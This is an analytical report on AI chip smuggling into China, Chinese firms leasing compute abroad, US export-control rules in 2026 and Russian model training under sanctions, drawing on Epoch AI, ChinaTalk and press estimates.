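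The second estimate is from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It gives a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation to estimate 312,000 for 2025. When the Super Micro charges became public, that one case led ChinaTalk to raise its 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000.

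Epoch AI also based its resale method on the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right. The estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes a lower share of these more powerful chips. Their estimates of the number of chips are closer.

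Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's case list. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and some of these servers may already be counted in the case list. Still, the gap makes it more plausible that smugglers moved well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if many of the individual allegations are wrong.

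### Where China's computing power comes from

China also makes AI chips and has bought many American ones legally. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei made roughly 700,000. Legal imports add about 460,000. Nearly half of that comes from 1.5 million H20s, and most of the rest from the A100, A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia sold before the US restricted them.

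| Source of chips inside China | H100-equivalents | Share with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate | Share with Epoch AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 25% | 23% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 or 660,000 | 25% | 33% |

Smuggled chips therefore probably supply between a quarter and a third of the computing power inside China. At the top of Epoch AI's range, they would supply more than half. The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk is less sure of the number of Chinese chips, which it puts at 560,000 to 1.1 million, and doubts that they all perform as advertised. If they don't, smuggled Nvidia chips matter more than their share suggests.

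A separate ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad. This supports the overall figure somewhat, but it cannot confirm the smuggling estimate, because an error there could be offset by an error in the much larger estimates for rented and Chinese-made chips.

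### Licences approved and chips delivered in 2026

The table stops before the United States began licensing H200 sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved sales of about 879,000 H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to records described in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

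Each of these chips counts for at least one H100-equivalent. If all of them had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's median for two years of smuggling. But an approval only allows a sale, and deliveries were far behind:

- In February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
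- By May about 10 companies had permission to buy, but none had received chips. In July the head of BIS said that shipments had begun but were very few, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports.
- By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October would pay for roughly 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price implied by several H100 cases on Epoch AI's list. Some of those chips may be among the H200s held in Hong Kong, so the number that reached the mainland legally is probably in the tens of thousands.

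The licensing system may also have attracted front companies. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls both fake companies used for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS approved any sales through either company.

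### Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence

For years Nvidia maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a position the Financial Times quoted in July 2025. The alleged schemes moved servers as ordinary freight, although Jensen Huang, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, argued that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack.

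The guilty pleas have since shown the claim to be wrong. Hsu admitted smuggling H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI lists 1,776 of his chips as having reached China. What Nvidia knew in 2025 is less clear. Its defenders say it may have had no verified evidence and cannot track every product after a sale. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month before the Financial Times report, so it already had doubts about one of its largest customers in the region. The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the smuggling or knew of it.

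### Smuggling since the end of 2025

There is no known estimate of chips smuggled in 2026 comparable to Epoch AI's for earlier years. Epoch AI's estimates rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but extrapolating to 2026 would be risky because part of the increase came from more powerful chips and from the block on H20 sales, which gave Chinese companies more reason to buy on the black market.

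The prosecutions and the action against Megaspeed may have closed some of the largest smuggling channels. Few licensed H200s have arrived to reduce demand for smuggled chips, and H200s are much weaker than the B200s and B300s that smugglers offer. Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

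## Do smuggled chips sit in clusters large enough to train on?

Epoch AI's total of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents doesn't show how the chips are grouped. A developer could train a good model on a single group of 5,000, but groups of 50 would be almost useless for training a large model unless their owners could pool them by using chips at several sites for one training run.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published details of its training. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 and reported training it on 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8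 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

### Known shipments and orders

The figures below come from Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. The last column shows how long each lot of chips would take to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training if one owner ran them all at a single site as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

| Reported lot | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
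|---|---|---|---|
| College student | 6 | 2 | about 160 years |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | 16 years |
| Typical company order from one vendor | 200 to 300 | 200 to 300, if H100s | 12 to 18 months |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | 2.4 years |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | 9 weeks |
| One broker's deal | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | 8 weeks |
| Order for an appliance company | 2,400 | 2,400 | 7 weeks |
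| Another broker's deals | 4,800 | 4,800 | 3 weeks |
| Two Singapore cases | 5,600 and 10,000 | 5,600 and 10,000 | 20 and 11 days |
| Chips not found at Megaspeed | up to 50,000 | up to 111,000 | 1 day |
| Super Micro | up to 80,000 | up to 141,000 | under 1 day |

The median of the 12 listed cases is about 2,200 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. If all the servers in the Super Micro case had gone to one site, they could have performed the estimated 5e26 FLOP of Grok 4's training in about 105 days.

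Other evidence points to many lots of this medium size. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites eight smuggling networks that each showed journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the appliance company's order, that means at least 2,000 H100s per network. CNAS found that Chinese online listings averaged about 1,200 chips in stock for servers and about 400 for cards sold separately.

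Smaller sales are probably more common than these figures suggest, since large deals attract more attention. Many of the sellers the Wall Street Journal interviewed in 2024 handled only dozens of chips a month.

### Why a shipment size is not a cluster size

One large shipment can end up in many places. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the servers went to China through a network of brokers, who may have divided them among dozens of customers. Hao Global's 1,776 chips are the total for the whole scheme and could also have gone to several buyers.

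A buyer can also combine small lots. Seven orders of 300 H100s would give one company as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The company would need network equipment to connect them. The chips should preferably be the same type, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones at each training step. A mix of A100s and H100s is therefore less useful than its total suggests, but mixing chip types is a much smaller problem than joining distant sites.

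The company that buys the chips may not be the one that trains on them. An appliance maker is unlikely to develop large language models, but it or its data-centre operator could rent 2,400 H100s to a company that does. Nvidia may not know who is using the chips either. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

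### Chips at Chinese data centres and universities

The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Shanghai data centre project whose operators offered restricted Nvidia chips as loan collateral. In the loan documents, one company listed a rack of 72 GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as do the B200 and B300. Another listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers, which would hold 256 H200s at the usual eight per server. The second company also received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, declared as storage equipment. At the stated price of $264,108 each, the shipment contained about 42 units. Bloomberg noted that this price was consistent with servers containing chips from Hopper, the H100's generation.

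The documents therefore show several hundred chips at the site, too few to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a reasonable time. But they cover only hardware used to secure loans, and local media say the site is designed for as many as 800,000 servers. Bloomberg could not establish how the GB300 rack reached China.

The largest known plan for a single site is in Yiwu County in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 H100s and H200s were meant for this state-owned site. They were among more than 115,000 that developers intended to install across 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, Bloomberg reported in July 2025. Nyocor, an energy company, planned a separate site with 2,000 H100s at first and about 5,000 eventually.

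These were only plans, though RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) says that at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won contracts by June 2025. US officials then thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, and people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle 100,000. The Super Micro indictment seems to weaken those doubts, since it implies that one network may have diverted about 80,000, but it does not show that anyone filled the Xinjiang sites with chips.

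Universities have acquired far fewer chips. The 56 restricted chips in the procurement records went to institutions in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Fifty-six chips are enough for experiments and for running existing models, but far too few for large-scale pre-training.

### DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell cluster

The most specific allegation about a leading Chinese laboratory concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300. By Nvidia's specifications, that many B200s would provide roughly as much computing power as 5,000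 H100s.

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* recounts a report by The Information, which cited six people familiar with the matter. They said the chips went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers. By their account, dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false descriptions and reassembled them in China. The dealers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because these are easier to move and maintain than large racks.

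Nvidia called smuggling of this kind "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China’s DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips ‘far-fetched’*. PhoneArena writes that DeepSeek denied the report and claimed to use H800s and Huawei chips. But PhoneArena quotes no statement, and other outlets reported that DeepSeek had not commented.

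In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how DeepSeek got them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official's claim makes the original report more credible, but the official offered no public evidence and may have relied on some of the same sources.

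### Traces in the published models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, claimed to have found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. All four companies publish their models' parameters, so outsiders can examine them.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A starting number called a seed determines the sequence, and the software divides the work among the chip's processing units. With 48 units, the first fills positions 1, 49, 97 and so on. With 40, it fills positions 1, 41, 81 and so on. The arrangement of the numbers therefore depends on how many units the chip has, which is 132 for the H100, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

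Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few almost unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a real B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows DePue had selected, and an H100 reproduced none. Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models DePue tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

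This is strong evidence of which chips created the starting numbers, at least for V4-Flash. For the other five models, an AMD chip with half or more of its units switched off could produce the same layout, though DePue considers that unlikely. DePue says researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named them. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

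The method cannot show where a chip was, who owned it or whether the rest of the training ran on the same hardware. A company could have rented the chips in Malaysia without smuggling anything. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has accused Moonshot of buying GB300 servers and also of using GB300s in Thailand.

DeepSeek may also have used more than one source of compute. V4-Flash has a layout that matches the B200 or B300, which fits the reports of smuggled eight-chip servers. The larger V4-Pro has a layout that matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in 72-chip racks. So even if the smuggling reports are right, DeepSeek may have trained V4-Pro on a different cluster, possibly abroad.

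DePue's estimates of cluster size are useful regardless of where the chips were. From V4-Flash's size and training data, he calculates that it needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. He estimates that V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each needed thousands for two to three months. He estimates that some of these clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 a chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips. Five of the lots on Epoch AI's list are at least that large, although three of them consist of less powerful H100s.

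Some leading Chinese models lack these traces. DePue found that the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips. Some Hopper chips were legal to sell to China when the companies bought them, and the layout does not distinguish an H800 from a smuggled H100.

### Can a smuggled cluster run without Nvidia's help?

In its response to the Xinjiang report, Nvidia said that data centres built with smuggled chips are inefficient and poor value when Huawei's chips are available locally. It also said that building a modern data centre takes extensive engineering support, and that Nvidia does not service or repair restricted products.

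Lack of support is a real disadvantage, because chips fail often during training. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, and blamed more than half on the chips or their memory. At the same rate, a cluster of 2,048 would have about one interruption a day. The operator has to find the fault, replace the affected server and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

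Others can do much of this work. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one of them could repair up to 500 a month. That would be more than enough for a cluster of 2,000. One of the companies at the Shanghai site advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s. In DeepSeek's case, if the reports are right, Nvidia or its partners had already set up and tested the servers before the smugglers took them apart.

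Chinese developers also seem less impressed by Chinese chips than Nvidia's statement implies. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that they often use these chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Exceptions include LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained without Nvidia chips. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027.

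Nvidia's argument is therefore more convincing for a cluster of 80,000 chips than for one of 2,000. A very large cluster needs a more complicated network and has many more failures to manage. No public evidence shows that anyone has built one from smuggled parts.

### Who would need to pool their chips?

A university with a handful of chips cannot train a large model from scratch, and a company with 200 to 300 H100s would need a year or more to repeat DeepSeek-V3. That company could still do useful work on an existing model. DeepSeek used only 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores on its answers.

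The Chinese state has more options. If it filled the planned site in Yiwu County with 80,500 H100s, they could supply 5e26 FLOP in about six months at 40% utilisation, without pooling chips across sites. It could also order companies to move their servers to one place, and smugglers have shown that servers can survive being taken apart and shipped. The site would need roughly 100 megawatts for the servers alone, and the owners would lose the use of their chips in the meantime. Pooling would be most attractive if the state wanted to avoid that disruption, or if no single site had enough power.

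A leading laboratory could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 or V4-Flash on a single smuggled lot of 2,000 to 5,000 chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had a lot that size. The claim that smuggled holdings are too small without pooling is much stronger for a run the size of Grok 4's, because no public report describes one laboratory holding anything close to 160,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The largest cluster reported for a Chinese developer's use outside China is ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, described in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It would supply about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and ByteDance would not have to smuggle any of the chips.

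## How do Chinese companies train on rented computers abroad?

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, plans to rent 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that would own them. Other leases work the same way. A company that may legally buy advanced US chips installs them outside the D:5 countries and rents them to a Chinese customer, often for years. These leases were lawful until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for all but fairly small ones.

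Because the chips stay abroad, the customer has to send its training data and code there and bring the finished model home. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text would come to about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver in 13 hours. Sending back the model's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 18 minutes on the same line. The much heavier traffic between chips during training stays inside the foreign data centre if the lease covers a single site.

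Some companies carry their training data abroad by hand. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 about four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The newspaper found no apparent breach of the law.

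### The known leases

Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a larger plan for about 500 Blackwell systems costing more than $2.5 billion. Each system would have about 72 chips, as many as Nvidia's largest racks. ByteDance reportedly wants them for research outside China and for its customers worldwide. It was also in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Aolani says that it follows the export rules and that its customers have no claim to the chips.

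ByteDance and Alibaba train their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report from November 2025. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, names Singapore and Malaysia as locations and says non-Chinese operators own and run the data centres. The move abroad accelerated after the US restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says the servers abroad use H20s, while Jacobs describes chips from the H100 and A100 families. Jacobs' account is more plausible because an operator in Singapore could buy chips stronger than the H20.

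INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, argues that these chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is roughly right for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but 2,300 B200s would provide as much compute as about 5,300 H100s, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about three weeks.

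Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, an article on a data-centre company's blog, identifies the provider as Datasection. Tencent had also arranged to lease 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle, reportedly for five years. Oracle cancelled that lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

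Less evidence is available about earlier rentals from American cloud companies. Tan counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, but the count doesn't show how many obtained it. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, though most seem to prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

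The table converts the reported leases to H100-equivalents and shows how long each would take to supply the estimated 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, assuming 40% utilisation and a single site.

| Customer and place | Provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to supply 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four engineers' employer, Malaysia | Not named | about 2,400 | 2,400, if H100s | 16 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | Not named | 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,300, if B200s | 7 years |
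| ByteDance, Indonesia (in talks) | Not named | over 7,000 B200s | about 16,000 | 2.5 years |
| Tencent, Japan | Datasection | 15,000 B200s | about 34,000 | 14 months |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | Aolani | 36,000 B200s | about 82,000 | 6 months |
| Tencent, Southeast Asia (cancelled) | Oracle | 100,000, type not reported | about 230,000, if B200s | 2 months |

A single lease can cover more than one building, and reports on the larger deals do not always show how the provider would divide the chips, so data on the sites are more informative. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's records of large data centres to track sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. The sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

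Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94% of that capacity. If they received the same share of the new capacity, each gained an average of about 220,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 160,000 needed to match Grok 4's training in 90 days. Several tenants may share a site, and they also need chips to run models for their users. But DayOne, which operates the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. A tenant with that much capacity at one site has little reason to combine it with chips elsewhere.

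### How much of China's computing power is rented?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives the underlying figures. The institute puts rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026, and at 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These shares are 22% and 32%, so "a quarter" slightly overstates the 2026 figure.

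The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. Neither press account explains how it counted the cloud capacity, which is the hardest part to count because providers rarely disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. For its 2027 figure, the institute also seems to have assumed that leasing would keep growing, since it was still urging Washington to restrict the practice.

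*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the upper limit at about 9 million H100-equivalents, which Chinese companies would reach only if they rented every available chip. The estimate starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use leaves 11 million, and adjusting for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million available to rent.

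King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from leases that journalists and companies have reported. King considers it closer to the truth than the ceiling if the reports are accurate. It could still be too low because it leaves out unreported leases.

ChinaTalk's estimate was about 1 million in April 2026, more than a third of its total for China. In November its estimate rose to roughly 1.2 million, but the rented share fell to a fifth because its new model gives a much higher figure for the rest of China's chips. The estimates of rented capacity therefore agree better than the percentages do, but this is partly because King and ChinaTalk both rely on Epoch AI's figures.

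A million rented H100-equivalents would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025, though the dates differ and the ranges overlap. Rented chips are probably also more useful for training. The rented share rises from a fifth to a third when ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it considers suitable for training the most advanced models.

### Renting compared with smuggling

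For a single training run, renting is much cheaper than buying smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 "rack" that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere has sold for $2.8 million in China. The $600,000 price suggests that the "rack" is an eight-chip server, so a smuggled B300 would cost about $350,000. Renting one cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that rate, a company could rent a B300 continuously for about five years before spending as much as a smuggled one cost.

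At those prices, renting 1,000 to 1,500 B300s for six to eight weeks, DePue's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would cost about $8 million to $16 million. Buying them at the reported Chinese price would cost $350 million to $525 million, though the buyer would keep the chips. Black-market prices were probably lower when chips were less scarce.

Long leases cost less per hour. Tencent's deal in Japan comes to $80,000 a chip, which would cover only 14 months at the October rental price for a B300. Tan says Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. These customers may pay more than others, though. Tom's Hardware reports a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese company would.

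Renting also makes it easier to get a large cluster. The provider can order thousands of matching chips, connect them to one network and get support from Nvidia. A buyer of smuggled chips may have to assemble a cluster from several batches and maintain it without that support.

Smuggling and renting also carry different legal risks. Smugglers have faced criminal charges in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, while the reported leases were generally open commercial contracts. Since November 2026, a provider that exceeds the limit for Chinese customers without a licence risks losing its supply of US chips. The difference is smaller when a customer rents through a shell company, because hiding who controls the customer could involve a false statement to the provider.

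A renter gives up some privacy because the provider owns the machines that hold the customer's data and parameters. Tan notes that cloud companies have the technical ability to inspect customers' work but generally say they do not. US law also allows the government to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. A military laboratory would presumably avoid putting sensitive data on such a system, but 11 state-linked entities sought access, which suggests that some institutions accept the risk.

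The greatest weakness of renting is that someone else can end it. Tencent lost 100,000 chips at once when Oracle cancelled. Smuggled servers keep working whatever the US government decides, as long as their owner can maintain them. A company that wants to do one very large training run soon would do better to rent, but one that expects tighter rules has a reason to pay the black-market price.

### Arguments for and against allowing it

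Nvidia defends foreign leasing. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the rules "by design" let companies build and operate clouds outside the controlled countries. Leasing earns money for Nvidia and American cloud companies and keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. It also leaves the chips where US officials have some chance of seeing who uses them.

Tan also argues that while Chinese companies depend on foreign data centres, Washington can threaten to cut them off, but it can use that threat only once. Acting too early might gain little and push China to make more of its own chips. Beijing could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic products. Governments in Southeast Asia may resent American rules for data centres in their countries.

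Opponents reply that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. A model trained in Malaysia is just as useful in China as one trained in Shanghai, and its owner can copy it without moving any hardware. Leasing also weakens the US position in talks over chip licences, because China needs the less powerful chips on offer less if its companies can rent better ones.

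This objection seems stronger than the claim about supervision. Keeping chips abroad helps officials find and count them, but not determine whether a tenant is training a shopping assistant or a military model. The intelligence benefit is also uncertain, since the largest known sites are in Malaysia and foreign companies run them.

The argument about revenue depends on whether other customers would rent the capacity. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. But when Asian providers began looking for American customers in November 2026, the hourly price of renting a B300 fell only 7% from the end of October, to $7.19. That was still 58% higher than a year earlier, so Nvidia and the providers may lose little money overall while demand stays this strong.

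How much the controls would slow China depends on whether its companies could replace the computers they rent abroad. Tom's Hardware puts China's expected 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million domestically designed chips, about 1 million of them made overseas, and demand at well over 5 million. These figures count chips of very different power, but they suggest that Chinese manufacturers could not quickly make up for lost leases.

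### The rush for capacity and the November 2026 rule

Demand for foreign capacity grew quickly in the year before the rule. The hourly price of renting a B300 rose by about 70% between November 2025 and the end of October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba sought long leases similar to Tencent's deal with Oracle, and Moonshot discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide almost as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies rent. BIS returned the applications without deciding on them.

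It is hard to tell how much of this was an attempt to get ahead of new restrictions, because Chinese companies were already short of chips and demand for AI computing was rising worldwide. But they had good reason to sign early. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, and that the limit applied only to new deals. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and has not confirmed it publicly.

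BIS announced its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, by Akshita Singh, cites a CNBC report that sellers have since told cloud providers to drop all their Chinese customers if they want more chips. This demand goes further than the rule, which allows small leases and lets providers apply for licences for larger ones. Some sellers were also looking for new buyers for chips they had intended for data centres with Chinese tenants.

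Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute compiles the price index, says providers across Asia are now offering their spare capacity to American customers. The fall in prices fits his account, but he says prices began to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule. He also has a commercial interest in this market because he is building an exchange for computing capacity.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has delayed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Reuters, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The rule covers both Hopper and Blackwell chips, and DePue's analysis linked Zhipu's latest model to Hoppers, so a lost lease could explain the delay. It is too early to see an effect on most other companies, because many leases are still running and a large model takes months to train.

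ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented capacity that the rule stops will delay the growth of the country's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The rule could stop a much smaller share, because it exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a feed. This exemption could matter a great deal for DayOne's sites if ByteDance is the main tenant. Chinese companies may also try to rent inside the United States, which the rule does not currently cover. Existing providers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

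## How have Russian laboratories trained large models under sanctions?

The best-known Russian language models come from Sber, Russia's biggest bank, which is state-controlled, and Yandex, which runs the country's leading search engine. Both have had far fewer chips than the Chinese companies that rent them in Malaysia. Sber has still released a series of large models since 2022, and it seems to have trained at least one of them on chips that came out after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia.

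### The computers Russia had before 2022

Sber built the supercomputers Christofari in 2019 and Christofari Neo in 2021. Based on the core counts in TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, Christofari has 1,200 V100s and Christofari Neo has 792 A100s, the generation after the V100. Data Center Dynamics reported "more than 700" A100s for Christofari Neo.

Yandex's largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100s, according to the company's *Supercomputers*. ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 for another. The third, Galushkin, has more than a hundred servers, or at least 800 A100s if each holds eight. Together, the three machines would have about 3,500 A100s or more.

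Measured by total processing performance (TPP), an A100 equals about 0.32 H100s and a V100 about 0.13. On that basis, Yandex had at least 1,100 H100-equivalents and Sber about 400. These estimates total about 1,500, fewer than the 1,776 chips Epoch AI lists for Hao Global, the Texas shell company.

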